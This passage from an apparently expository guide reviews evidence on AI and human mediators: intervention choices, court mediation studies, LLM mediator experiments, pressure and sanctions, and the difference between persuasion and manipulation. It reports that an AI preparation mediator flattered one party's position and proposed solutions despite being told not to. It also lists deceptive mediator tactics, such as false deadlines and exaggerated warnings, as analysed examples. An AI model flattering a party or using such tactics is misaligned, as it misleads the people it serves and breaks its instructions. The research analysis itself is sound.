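2. The operator explains what it will do with the interviews and how the mediator divides gains.
3. The mediator interviews each party separately, starting with open questions before it suggests any terms.
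4. It drafts one replacement, and a separate check removes anything that would expose a confidence.
5. Each party sees the old and new deals side by side, with a plain explanation of what every new term would require of them.
6. Each party answers in private, and the new deal takes effect only if both accept.
7. Some months later, the operator asks whether the parties carried out the new terms and whether they still prefer them.

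The last step matters because a system can fail while its acceptance rate stays high. Parties may ignore the added terms or argue over them. If proposals keep shifting money towards the same kind of party, the rule for dividing gains may be faulty, or parties of that kind may have learned to exaggerate. If first agreements cover less over time, or more first rounds end in impasse, that would suggest people are saving terms for the second stage.

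The procedure does nothing for parties who can't reach a first deal, and little for those with only a sum of money to divide. It also can't repair an unfair bargain. If a tenant has signed away a deposit under pressure, the landlord can veto any replacement that gives it back. The veto makes disclosure safer, but it also protects whoever did well in the first deal. In a heated dispute, a party may also reject a proposal because the other side would gain from it.

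## Choosing what the mediator says during a dispute

Parties have to reach a deal before anyone can improve it, and a mediator helps them do this one message at a time. Suppose a buyer orders a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and complains that the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each then posts a bad review of the other. After every message between them, a mediator has to decide whether to speak, what kind of message to send, and whether to send it to both of them or privately to one of them, in a caucus.

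| Choice | Example in the jersey dispute |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | Let the seller answer the buyer |
| Reflect | "You felt accused of cheating when you read that review." |
| Ask | "What would you need before you took the review down?" |
| Propose | "Would you give a refund if the jersey came back and the review came down?" |
| Assess | "The platform would probably side with the buyer." |
| Use a caucus | Say any of these to the seller alone |

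Reflecting and asking belong to facilitation, and proposing is formulation. Assessing means giving an opinion on the strength of someone's case, and it can turn into pressure (covered in the next section).

### What observers recorded in Maryland's courts

Some of the most detailed evidence on these choices comes from Maryland, where the District Court offers mediation on the day of trial in disputes such as small claims and landlord-tenant cases. In *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), a study for the state's Administrative Office of the Courts, Lorig Charkoudian and colleagues observed 116 cases and classified what the mediators and parties said. They surveyed 269 participants before and after the session, interviewed 114 of them by phone about four months later, and checked court records after a year.

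The researchers then found three groups of kinds of statement that tended to occur together. "Eliciting" meant asking the parties for solutions, summarising those under discussion and asking how they would work. "Reflecting" meant restating a party's feelings or underlying interests. "Offering" meant giving opinions and promoting the mediator's own solutions. The table shows what was associated with more of each, and with more time in caucus.

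| More of this | Agreement that day | Parties' views that day | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | More likely | Listened to each other and controlled the outcome together | Fewer returns to court for enforcement |
| Reflecting | No clear difference | Other side took responsibility; talking can make a difference | No clear difference |
| Offering | No clear difference | No clear difference | Less satisfied with the outcome |
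| Caucus | No clear difference | Mediator controlled the outcome; less satisfied | More returns to court for enforcement |

Some of these differences are large, but the estimates are imprecise. When the eliciting score was one unit higher (roughly one standard deviation), the odds of agreement were about 3.4 times as high (margin of error 1.3 to 8.6). When caucuses took up another 10 percent of the session, the odds of a return to court were about 1.8 times as high (margin of error 1.1 to 2.8).

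The figure for agreement probably overstates the effect of eliciting. Summaries had the most weight in the eliciting score, and the researchers counted restating what the parties had already agreed and handing them a written agreement as summaries. Mediators do these things mainly in cases that settle, so a settlement would have raised the score. The link with fewer returns to court is harder to explain this way, because that analysis controlled for whether the parties had agreed.

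Mediators also chose what to say as they went along, and may have separated parties because the parties already distrusted each other. The researchers adjusted for signs of hostility, such as earlier calls to the police, but couldn't measure everything a mediator notices. They tested many outcomes, so a few of the links may be due to chance. They recorded only what a mediator did, so a clumsy reflection counted the same as a perceptive one.

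The Maryland Judiciary ran a companion study of 135 custody cases, in which observers tracked 35 kinds of behaviour. The Resolution Systems Institute, which studies court mediation, concludes from the two studies that greater use of caucus "leads to poorer outcomes overall". That causal claim is too strong, because the studies didn't control what the mediators did.

### How typical the Maryland findings are

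*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association and found no technique that had the same effect in every study. Asking the disputants for suggestions has the best record, since it generally increased settlement and none of the studies found that it did harm. Caucuses generally increased settlement in disputes between unions and employers but made no difference in other kinds of disputes.

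The review gives more support to proposals than the Maryland study does. Of 11 studies of mediators who suggested options, seven found more settlement in at least some comparisons, and one found less. Of eight studies of mediators who recommended a particular settlement, four found more settlement and four found no effect. Unlike Bercovitch and Lee, Wissler counts these proposals separately from pressure.

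Proposals that help produce a settlement can still worsen the parties' experience of mediation. In one study of civil lawsuits, cases were more likely to settle if the mediator recommended a particular settlement, but the parties felt more pressured and thought the process was less fair. When mediators in the same study suggested options instead, the parties also felt more pressured, but they didn't think the process was less fair, and they were no more likely to settle. The effect of suggestions may also depend on how hostile the parties are. In a study of several kinds of dispute, suggestions were associated with more settlement when the parties were hostile and less when they weren't.

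The evidence on assessments is even less consistent. One study of four courts compared cases in which the mediator said what the claim was worth with cases in which the mediator did not. Settlement was more likely after an assessment in one court, less likely in another, and no different in the other two. A builder therefore can't assume that an AI's prediction of the verdict will help the parties settle, even if the prediction is accurate.

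### Early tests on finished disputes

The first tests of AI mediators did not use live disputes. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Jinzhe Tan and colleagues gave language models and novice human mediators disputes that researchers had written. The models did at least as well as the novices at choosing a type of intervention and wording it.

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded jersey disputes between people and rate the need for a mediator from 1 to 10 at each exchange. The ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that the parties resolved. These averages include the final exchanges, when the failure may have been obvious, so they don't show that GPT-4 could predict an impasse early. The researchers also asked 106 people to compare an AI intervention with a novice's, and 71 preferred the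 AI's.

In a second study, Hale and colleagues put novice human mediators into 98 live disputes. The more closely a novice's behaviour matched what a language model would have done, the better the outcome. But a novice may find it easier to act like the model in a dispute that is already going well.

### An AI mediator in live disputes

James Hale and Jonathan Gratch then tested an AI mediator in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the jersey seller in a text chat, and OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each seller had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator.

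Sellers divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, their own review and apologies. They could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they had said mattered most. The buyer always had 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its bad review up. Suppose a seller put 20 points on avoiding a refund and 50 on getting that review removed. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gains 43 points and the seller gains 30.

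Hale and Gratch scored integrative potential from 0 to 1, based on how differently the two sides divided their points. By their formula, a seller who put 15 points on each of the other two issues would give this pair a score of 0.37. A seller with the experiment's average allocation would lower it to about 0.08, leaving much less to trade. The mediators could see both sides' points, so they didn't have to get the parties to reveal their priorities.

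Two models shared the AI mediator's work. After each message, GPT-5 mini read the conversation and rated from 1 to 10 whether to intervene. Its instructions listed five reasons for doing so:

- the conversation had become hostile
- the parties were deadlocked
- they were misunderstanding each other
- one was demanding something the other couldn't possibly give
- one had asked for the mediator's help

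They also told it to consider how recently it had last intervened. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both parties; otherwise the mediator stayed silent.

One exchange in the paper, mediated by a human, shows how difficult this judgement can be. The mediator asked the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed, but also wanted an apology and the buyer's review taken down. The buyer accepted the return, insisted that the seller's review come down too, and refused to apologise. The mediator said nothing. The seller then sent an angry message refusing to negotiate with "customers like this", and the buyer walked away.

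Hale and Gratch give no AI rating for this exchange. The buyer's refusal to apologise could have looked like a deadlock and justified a high rating, but the buyer and seller had also just agreed on the refund, which might have lowered it. The AI would have stayed silent at a rating of 7, as the human did, but at 8 it would have had a chance, before the seller replied, to point out what the two had already settled.

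This method rates how badly the talks are going, but a mediator also needs to know whether a message would help. Hale and Gratch chose a cutoff of 7 because, in recorded disputes, it produced more interventions when the talks ended in impasse. They had no data on which of those interventions would have prevented an impasse.

### What changed when the AI mediated

| Result | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
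|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | None |

The differences in impasse rates were not statistically significant. The AI's rate was 10.7 percentage points lower than the novices', but the margin of error runs from about 30 points lower to 8 points higher. A later section gives the number of disputes needed for a reliable comparison.

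There is better evidence that the AI calmed the sellers. GPT-4.1 scored the emotion in each seller's messages, and the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after. The score didn't fall significantly around the novices' messages. People may calm down after an outburst without help, so Hale and Gratch also checked the unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have intervened, and found no significant fall there either.

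The measure of negative emotion, which combined anger, fear and sadness, is weak. When people rated a sample of the messages, their scores correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58), but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Fear contributed about as strongly as anger to the result, so some of the improvement is in fear scores that the human ratings didn't support.

The AI may also have helped the parties find trades. As integrative potential rose, the two sides' combined points tended to rise more with the AI than with a novice, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Hale and Gratch counted an impasse as zero points, so fewer walkaways, rather than better trades, could explain the pattern. They also left the unmediated disputes out of this analysis, so it can't show whether the AI did better than no mediator.

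Using an AI as the buyer probably made the disputes harder to resolve. In earlier research where people played both roles, about one in five disputes ended in impasse, compared with more than half of the unmediated disputes in this study. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer because many human buyers never show anger, and they wanted disputes that needed a mediator. But a language model may respond more readily than an angry customer to a carefully worded proposal, so the results may not apply to disputes between two people.

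Simulations in which AI plays both parties, like the one Wei and colleagues used for training, rely even more on this resemblance. They are an easy way to find faults, such as a mediator that keeps interrupting, but weak evidence that real disputants would accept the mediator's proposals.

### Preparing each party before they meet

Private conversations before the session may help, depending on their purpose. Wissler reports that early meetings aimed at building trust increased settlement and reduced later conflict, while those aimed at getting a party to accept a proposal had no effect or made things worse. Many human mediators skip this stage. In a survey of more than 1,000, 34 percent had no substantive discussion with the parties beforehand in civil cases, and 61 percent had none in family cases.

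In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus compared an AI system with professional mediators. They asked 38 students to prepare for a negotiation with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to a system built on GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, the students' confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by 0.80 with the AI and 0.73 with the mediators. The AI's estimates of the students' preferences had 36 percent less error than the mediators'.

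But the AI may have made students less willing to compromise. On average, they rated the importance of each issue 0.20 higher after talking to the AI and 0.36 lower after talking to a professional. Bergen and Kraus connect this with the excessive affirmation described earlier. In their sample conversation, a student doesn't want to dust or vacuum, and the AI calls this "reasonable as a preference".

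Reflecting doesn't require this kind of approval. The Maryland researchers' example of a reflection is "it sounds like you felt shocked when you received that cut off notice", which names a feeling without endorsing the party's position. Affirming one party could do more damage when both are present. In Maryland's custody cases, a group of mediator behaviours that included praising or agreeing with one parent was associated with more hostile court filings afterwards. The group also included criticising a parent and telling parents how to behave, so praise may not have been the cause.

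Bergen and Kraus had a second model check each message before the student saw it. It rejected only 2.6 percent of messages, perhaps because each compliment seemed harmless alone. Under the stricter instructions that reduced affirmation, it intervened in 22.2 percent. Trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, but with only 22 students the test could easily have missed a real increase. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether these students became more flexible. The students never negotiated afterward, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of preparation leads to better deals.

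### Whether an AI mediator should propose so much

In the Maryland research, parties were less satisfied months later if the mediator had offered more opinions and solutions. Hale and Gratch couldn't tell whether the same was true of their AI's frequent proposals, because they didn't contact their sellers again and people playing a role have no real outcome to regret. An AI could therefore do well in their experiment and still produce settlements that parties come to dislike.

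The AI's wording makes the conflict smaller. In a typical message, the AI summarised what each side wanted and asked whether they would consider either of two packages. The Maryland observers would probably have counted the summary as eliciting. They counted questions that suggest a solution separately. These questions made up only 1 or 2 percent of the mediators' statements and carried little weight in the offering score, which mostly reflected opinions and statements promoting the mediator's own solution. So the Maryland study is a clearer warning against an AI that argues for its own solution than against one that asks about several.

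The AI's messages also used about three techniques each on average, compared with about one for the novices' messages. The AI asked for clarification, showed that it was listening, and suggested trades more often than the novices did. Any of these differences could have calmed the sellers, so the experiment doesn't show that the proposals were responsible.

A cautious design would have the AI ask each party for solutions first, and propose options only if they run out of ideas. It could let each party respond to a proposal in private, so that accepting doesn't look like weakness. One employment mediator used this approach when she thought the parties were stuck or a proposal could close the remaining gap, and cases in which she made a proposal were more likely to settle. A builder would have to check that the AI follows the design. Bergen and Kraus told their AI mediator not to offer solutions,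 yet in the sample conversation it advises the student to offer a different chore.

The court findings on caucuses are harder to apply. The theory covered earlier gives parties a reason to confide in a mediator, but the Maryland parties who spent longer in caucus were less satisfied. Part of the harm may come from waiting alone while the mediator talks to the other side. An AI could avoid this by talking to both parties privately at the same time, but each might still wonder what it was telling the other. Caucuses took up only 8 percent of the average Maryland session, so the study provides little evidence about a service that conducts the whole mediation in private chats. For now, it seems sensible to use a caucus for a specific purpose, such as learning a party's priorities, and then return to the joint conversation.

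AI should make these questions easier to study. Wissler notes that human mediators can hardly follow a script while responding to real people, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one technique. A developer could randomly assign disputes to two versions of an AI mediator whose instructions differ only in whether it may propose terms. Months later, the developer could ask the parties whether the settlement is working. The models in the experiments above, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, are older than those in use in December 2026. Newer models may find better trades or simply propose more of them, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison after changing models.

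## Deciding how much pressure the mediator may apply

The mediators in the jersey disputes could only talk. If the buyer and seller rejected every proposal, the mediator had nothing left to try. A mediator with leverage can also penalize the parties for refusing a deal or reward them for accepting one.

### What could give an AI mediator leverage

Rewards and penalties are the most obvious sources of leverage. Others are expertise, information that the parties lack, control over the agenda, and the ability to guarantee that both sides will keep the deal. The table shows which of these sources software could have, as inferred from what online platforms can already do.

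| Source of leverage | An AI mediator that only sends messages | The platform running it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | None | Waive a fee, release a payment early |
| Penalties | None, except ending the session | Charge a fee, hold a payment, suspend an account |
| Expertise | Forecast how a court would rule | Base the forecast on thousands of past disputes |
| Information | Whatever the parties type | Delivery records, payment records |
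| Agenda control | Choose the order of issues and the timing of proposals | Set deadlines and decide what happens if nobody replies |
| Guarantees | None | Hold the money until both sides have performed |

The platform controls everything in the table that involves money or access, but a mediator can also apply pressure with words alone. *Cultural Contingencies of Mediation* (Salmon, 2012) describes a study in which 54 professional mediators sorted 36 tactics into groups. They grouped pointing out the costs of disagreement with pressing the parties hard to compromise, and put suggesting a settlement in a different group.

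If an independent court will decide the case, a mediator's assessment that the buyer would probably win is a forecast, and the seller can ask what it is based on. If the platform will decide the case itself, the seller may reasonably hear "the platform would probably side with the buyer" as a threat. An operator could reduce this problem by denying its decision-makers access to the mediation records and telling the parties that it does so.

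### How a penalty changes what the parties will sign

In the oven example, asking $7,000 gave the baker a certain gain of $1,000, but asking $8,900 gave $1,450 on average, even though half the sales fell through. Now suppose the mediator can fine the baker *f* dollars if the talks fail. Asking $8,900 is then worth

½ × 2,900 − ½ × *f* = 1,450 − *f*/2,

which is less than $1,000 once the fine exceeds $900. With a fine of $1,000, the baker asks for $7,000, every sale goes through, and the mediator never collects anything.

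On average, the threat raises the combined gain from $1,500 to $2,000, but it reduces the baker's share from $1,450 to $1,000 and increases the café owner's from $50 to $1,000. A baker who understood this would turn the mediator down if the platform's terms of service allowed it.

A fine can also produce a deal that should never have happened. Suppose the baker would accept no less than $6,000, the café would pay no more than $5,800, and changing the delivery date would not help. If failing to agree costs each of them $150, the baker will accept as little as $5,850 and the café will pay up to $5,950. If they sign at $5,900, each is $100 worse off than if they had never met the mediator, but the operator's statistics still count the deal as a success.

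### What pressure achieved in wars and crises

Beardsley and colleagues compared the effects of facilitation, formulation and pressure on three outcomes. Pressure had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped to end the crisis. Facilitation did the most to reduce tension in the long term, though this doesn't mean that pressure made tension worse. Beardsley and colleagues recommend that mediators use a balance of styles.

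Wilkenfeld and colleagues also found that mediators managed crises better by applying pressure than by facilitating. In their historical data, mediation in general was associated with more compromise and more agreements. In their experiments, mediated crises were shorter and the parties were more satisfied with the outcome. But the simulated crises ended with the experiment, so we can't tell from them whether the agreements would have lasted.

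Lindsay Reid studied civil war mediation between 1989 and 2006, including how long agreements lasted. According to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*, Reid distinguishes "capability leverage", material strength used to reward or punish, from "credibility leverage", which comes from information, knowledge of the conflict and a visible commitment to the peace process. Capability leverage made a signed agreement more likely. Agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those without it, although they could take longer to reach.

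Only part of credibility leverage seems likely to carry over to software. An AI mediator can read everything the parties have written and know the dispute in detail. But a diplomat who spends months on one war also shows commitment, because a diplomat's time is scarce. Software doesn't have that limit, so an AI mediator doesn't show commitment by staying available through a long conversation.

### Why agreements made under pressure may not last

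Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, explains why mediated agreements may not last. Mediation helps the parties settle in the short run, but it can also create artificial incentives. When the mediator's influence later fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached alone. Beardsley tested this on international crises from 1918 to 2001.

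Fearon's $100 dispute shows how a settlement reached under pressure can become unstable after the mediator leaves. Fighting is worth $30 to A, who will accept any larger share. B overestimates its chance of winning at 95 percent and insists on $75, which leaves A $25, so no split satisfies both. If the mediator threatens to fine A $10 for refusing, fighting is worth only $20 to A, and A accepts the $25. Once the mediator leaves, the threat ends. Fighting is again worth $30 to A, more than the $25 from the agreement, so A has a reason to reopen the dispute.

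Rewards have the same weakness. Suppose a marketplace waives a seller's fees for three months, and in return the seller agrees to supply a customer with spare parts at a loss for a year. Once the waiver ends, the seller has a reason to stop. Beardsley's *The mediation dilemma* describes concessions like this, which the parties formally accept but can't sustain.

Many disputes that AI is likely to mediate end with a single payment, which leaves little to reopen, and courts may enforce the settlement if someone tries. Too much pressure in such cases would probably lead to regret, complaints and lost customers more than to broken agreements. Arrangements that people have to keep up, such as custody schedules or noise rules between neighbours, are more like ceasefires.

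The kind of pressure may matter too. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, and military pressure with longer peace. Economic pressure had no long-run effect, but it mostly coincided with diplomatic sanctions, so their effects are hard to separate. The result for military pressure conflicts with Peace Science Digest's advice that mediators never threaten military action. The result is compatible with Beardsley's mechanism if outsiders who have committed troops tend to keep up pressure longer than those who have only issued demands.

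By the same reasoning, a platform that holds a deposit for as long as the agreement runs should produce longer-lasting agreements than one that charges a single fee for refusing. The deposit would help keep an unfair agreement in force just as well as a fair one.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure durability. Beardsley looked at how the risk of breakdown changes over time, while Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg's reanalysis of that work measured the share of agreements still standing after a given time. The two measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose that 2 percent of pressured agreements break down in each of the first three years and 15 percent of the survivors in each later year, while other agreements break down at a steady 8 percent a year. In the fourth year, pressured agreements have the higher risk of breakdown, but a larger share of them is still standing at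 the end of it (about 80 percent, against 72 percent of the others).

| Years since signing (invented figures) | Pressured agreements still standing | Other agreements still standing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% |
| 6 | 58% | 61% |

From the fourth year, agreements reached under pressure from the mediator have a higher yearly risk of failing than those reached without it, but until the sixth year a larger share of them are still in force. Someone might therefore choose pressure if they need two years of peace, but they should not if they need ten.

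In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepts that the share of agreements still standing makes the policy trade-off clearer. Beardsley also concedes that lighter forms of mediation do less for stability than the original analysis suggested, but maintains that almost all of its implications still hold. The concession weakens the case for choosing a gentle mediator purely to make an agreement last.

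### Whether hard cases explain the failures

Defenders of pressure can reasonably reply that mediators may push hardest in the worst conflicts, where agreements would be fragile whatever the mediator did.

Direct evidence supports the first half of this reply. Lindgren (2017), in *Peacemaking Up Close*, gave international mediators a description of a conflict, randomly varied how intense the fighting was, and asked how they would proceed. Those who read about intense fighting chose a more directive style, using more leverage on the parties. Lindgren's interviews with 46 mediators suggested that their motive was concern about the human cost of continued war rather than fear for their own reputations.

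Selection can also make a mediator look more effective than they are. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006) gives the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel as an example. The two countries had fought five wars, Egypt's president had already visited Jerusalem, and neither side wanted to alienate the United States, so President Carter began with parties who were close to ready to settle. In Congo's war of 1998 to 2002, a series of mediators failed before South Africa succeeded. Seven states and several rebel groups were fighting, and hardly anyone could have settled that war quickly. After accounting for how mediation comes about, Beardsley found that it worked best when the most resourceful mediators were willing to use every tactic they had, and when the parties weren't just stalling.

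Pechenkina dealt with the problem by comparing the most similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and the results held. But matching can only account for recorded differences. Rohner reviewed research on peace agreements and concludes that it has been difficult to establish that mediation has any causal effect.

The experiments avoid the selection problem, but they measure whether people sign, not whether agreements last. The evidence on whether agreements last comes from historical records, which don't fully avoid the problem. It seems fairly safe to say that pressure gets people to sign. It is plausible that pressure also makes agreements fragile, and the mechanism is clear, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even if the effect is large, pressure may sometimes be worth using. According to The National's review of Beardsley's book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley grants that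 mediation can be the better choice even when it leaves poor prospects for a long peace.

### A computer mediator that could fine people

In *Cultural contingencies of mediation*, Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues (2013) tested pressure from software. They paired 55 American students with 55 Turkish students, who talked in English by video and sent formal offers through a website. Each pair played tenants in the same apartment building who were quarrelling about noise, garbage, a patio, a basketball court and parking. The pairs had 28 minutes to agree on all five issues. If they failed, each student got 280 points, the same as in the worst possible agreement. Five pairs failed.

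The researchers randomly gave each pair no mediator, a mediator that only proposed terms, or one that could also punish. The mediator was a version of AutoMed, a program that Michal Chalamish and Sarit Kraus had built several years before language models could hold a conversation, but participants were led to believe it was an experienced human playing the building manager. The researchers excluded two pairs in which someone suspected otherwise, leaving 53.

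AutoMed was given each tenant's ranking of the issues, but not the exact points. Whenever a tenant made or accepted an offer, it identified the issues under discussion, estimated which solutions would be best for both tenants, and usually proposed one only if its estimates showed both gaining. If the tenants reached a full agreement, it searched for a better one.

The version with sanctions checked for three kinds of behaviour: making no offers, making offers that were very bad for the other tenant, and rejecting offers that were good for both. When it found one, it first sent the tenant a threat. If the tenant improved, it withdrew the threat. Otherwise, it deducted points.

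| Sanction | Points lost | Share of the 280-point fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the tenant on probation | 60 | 21% |
| Reporting the dispute to the tenant's workplace | 90 | 32% |
| Advising the company to evict the tenant | 120 | 43% |

On average, pressure made no clear difference to the quality of the agreements, but its effect depended on how difficult the pair was. Before negotiating, participants had rated how much they wanted a mediator, how much they trusted the other person, and how willing they were to make concessions, and had answered questions about their confidence and interest in dealing with other cultures. Pairs with low scores, the more difficult ones, reached better agreements under pressure, while pairs with high scores reached worse ones.

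Salmon and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 1,000, where 1,000 means that no alternative would have helped one tenant without hurting the other. The average was 758. Their estimates imply that pressure produced agreements about 165 points better than the average of the three conditions in pairs who were one standard deviation less keen than average on having a mediator, and about 130 points worse in pairs who were one standard deviation keener. The pattern was statistically significant for openness to mediation and for trust, and just short of significant for the other two measures.

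This is thin evidence for a builder to rely on. Only 18 of the analysed pairs had a mediator with sanctions. The mediator sent a total of 11 threats to eight of those pairs and punished someone in one pair. All 18 pairs knew that it could punish them, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the threats. It also provides almost no evidence about actual fines. A study of this size can detect only large effects, and the significant results of small studies tend to be exaggerated. Difficulty wasn't randomly assigned, so pairs with low trust may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured.

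Several earlier studies that Salmon and colleagues cite, mostly of human mediators, make the pattern more credible. In those studies, pressure worked in difficult disputes but backfired in mild ones, where people resent attempts to control them. The pattern is also more credible because the threat that is never carried out has the effect the oven example predicts.

The results on satisfaction supported the theory less. Of the four measures of difficulty, only willingness to concede predicted whether pressure left people more or less satisfied with the outcome, and none predicted its effect on their overall satisfaction. The version of the mediator that only proposed terms had no significant effect on any result, so the study doesn't show that a gentler mediator would have been better for the easy pairs.

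This would be hard to apply in a real service. Salmon and colleagues estimate that pressure helps pairs who score below about 4.4 on the seven-point scale of openness to mediation and harms pairs who score above it. The average pair scored 4.2, so an operator who pressured everyone would gain roughly nothing, and one who wanted to pressure only the difficult pairs would have to classify many who score close to the threshold. A questionnaire might work the first time, but people would give trusting answers once they learned that those answers protect them from fines.

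The triggers would also cause problems in a real dispute, where an AI mediator would often have to guess what each party cared about. AutoMed could judge whether an offer was good for both tenants because the experimenters had told it what each one cared about. Suppose the café owner rejects early delivery because builders are replacing the café's doorway that week. A mediator that hadn't been told about the building work would treat the owner as turning down $300 for no reason, and issue a threat.

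People may also react differently to a threat when they know it comes from a machine. Of the computer mediators in the experiments described so far, only this one could fine anyone. The language-model mediators that Hale and Gratch, Bergen and Kraus, and Yang and Nyarko tested could ask, suggest and draft, but they couldn't penalise anyone, so those experiments don't show what happens when a language model has that power.

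### Mediators who are rude to both sides

A mediator with no leverage can still apply pressure by being unpleasant. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Hostile Mediators* (Zhang, Gino and Norton, 2017) reports five experiments in which a mediator's hostility helped. In one of them, 79 groups of three negotiated in an online chat room. Scientific American's *Why Hostility Can Bring People Closer Together* reports that 85 percent of negotiators with a hostile mediator reached an agreement, compared with 59 percent of those with a nice one. If the groups were split about evenly, the margin of error puts that difference between about 7 and 45 percentage points.

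*The Surprising Effectiveness of Hostile Mediators* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2019) reproduces a script in which the mediator is openly hostile, offering to help "people who are incapable of resolving conflict, like yourselves". Hostility doesn't change what a deal is worth, so it isn't pressure in the sense used for fines and rewards. Zhang, Gino and Norton argue that it works by giving the two sides a common enemy, which makes them feel closer to each other. The effect disappeared when the mediator was hostile to only one side.

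Gino has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies, but the accusations give no particular reason to distrust these experiments. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reports that six researchers asked 143 of Gino's co-authors to say who had collected the data for 138 joint papers. On the project's website, Many Co-Authors (2023), Zhang and Norton state that Zhang collected and analysed all the data for this paper, and that nobody else had access to the files.

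The setting is a better reason for caution. Resolution Systems Institute's *Tough Love* (2016) points out that the participants were strangers in a simulated dispute, had no future together, and could negotiate without the mediator. That last feature may matter a lot for AI. The two sides could message each other privately during the mediated meeting and talked again after the mediator had left, so they had a chance to unite against the mediator. They would not have that chance in a service where every message passes through the chatbot.

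Resolution Systems Institute also worries that people who already expect unfair treatment from courts may see a mediator's hostility as more unfair treatment. The researchers' own blog post, *Conflict mediators who use a dose of hostility can be surprisingly effective*, warns that constant hostility may drive the parties further apart and ruin long-term relationships.

A developer could easily make a chatbot rude, but rudeness would be a poor substitute for leverage. If an airline paid for a rude chatbot to mediate its dispute with a customer, the customer would probably blame the airline, and the airline would have no reason to feel insulted. The two would then be unlikely to unite against the mediator as a common enemy. The more useful finding from these experiments is that nice mediators did no better than neutral ones, so an AI mediator may lose little by being plain and brief.

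### Matching pressure to the dispute

Pressure helps with some obstacles but is useless or harmful with others, so a mediator should first work out why the talks are stuck. The following rule combines the evidence above with the theory, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| What is blocking a deal | What to try first | Whether to add pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has seen a possible trade | Ask about priorities, then propose | No |
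| One side is hiding its limit | Check records, or use a published rule | Perhaps, but a fine moves money to the other side |
| One side doubts the other's promise | Hold the money until both perform | Only a penalty for breaking the deal |
| One side won't make or answer offers | Ask why, then warn | Yes, if the penalty is small and known in advance |
| Both would be better off walking away | End the talks | No |

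The case in the last row is the hardest to recognise, because a party with nothing to gain behaves much like a party that is bluffing. To limit the damage from mistakes, total penalties should be no larger than the cost that an impasse imposes on others. Suppose a failed mediation costs the platform $150, because an employee then has to review the case. If the platform passes this on as $75 each, the baker with the $6,000 limit will accept no less than $5,925 and the café with the $5,800 limit will pay no more than $5,875. They walk away, which is the right result, since a sale would cost the two of them $200 in total and save the platform only $150. With the earlier fines of $150 each, they would have signed.

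If the parties have to maintain an agreement over time, the incentive should last as long as the agreement does. If the platform can't sustain an incentive for that long, it is safer not to use one. Sanctions, like the decision to quit, are safer left to fixed code than to a language model. Each party also needs a warning, a chance to explain and a human who can cancel the penalty. No fine should be so large that a party can't realistically refuse a settlement, because the mediator would then be imposing it.

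An operator can look for signs that the pressure is too high:

- Many parties sign soon after a threat, on terms barely better than their fallback, or worse.
- Agreements start to fail when a fee waiver or a deposit runs out.
- Threats are as common in friendly disputes as in bitter ones.
- More people decline mediation when they have a choice.
- The mediator actually collects many fines. A well-judged threat should rarely need carrying out, so frequent fines suggest that people don't understand the rule, don't believe it, or have good reasons to refuse.

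## Telling persuasion from manipulation

Fines and threats are out in the open, so a party can weigh them. A mediator can also influence a party in ways the party doesn't notice. Suppose the baker is asking $8,000 for the oven and the café owner has offered $7,000. After talking to the café owner, the mediator has evidence of a 40 percent chance that the café will walk away at $8,000. It then talks to the baker alone and could try any of these:

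| Act | What the mediator tells the baker |
|---|---|
| True warning | "There's maybe a 40 percent chance that they'll walk away at $8,000." |
| Exaggerated warning | "They'll almost certainly walk away at $8,000." |
| Selective report | "They've seen another oven for $7,000." (The café owner also said that its door was cracked, and let the mediator repeat both facts.) |
| False deadline | "Their offer runs out at five o'clock." (It has no time limit.) |
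| Flattery | "You've been the reasonable one. Someone as fair as you could take $500 off." (The café owner hears the same praise.) |

The true warning is rational persuasion because it offers a reason the baker can examine and perhaps reject. Open pressure changes the consequences of refusing. Deception creates a false belief. Manipulation is broader than deception, since a mediator can exploit someone's judgement without saying anything false, as in the selective report.

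### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The table applies three of their accounts to the five acts. The verdicts are inferences, because the accounts weren't written for mediators.

| Act | Is the influence hidden? | Does it cause a faulty mental state? | Does it bypass reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warning | No | No | No |
| Exaggerated warning | Yes | Yes, a false belief | No |
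| Selective report | Yes | Yes, a false overall picture | No |
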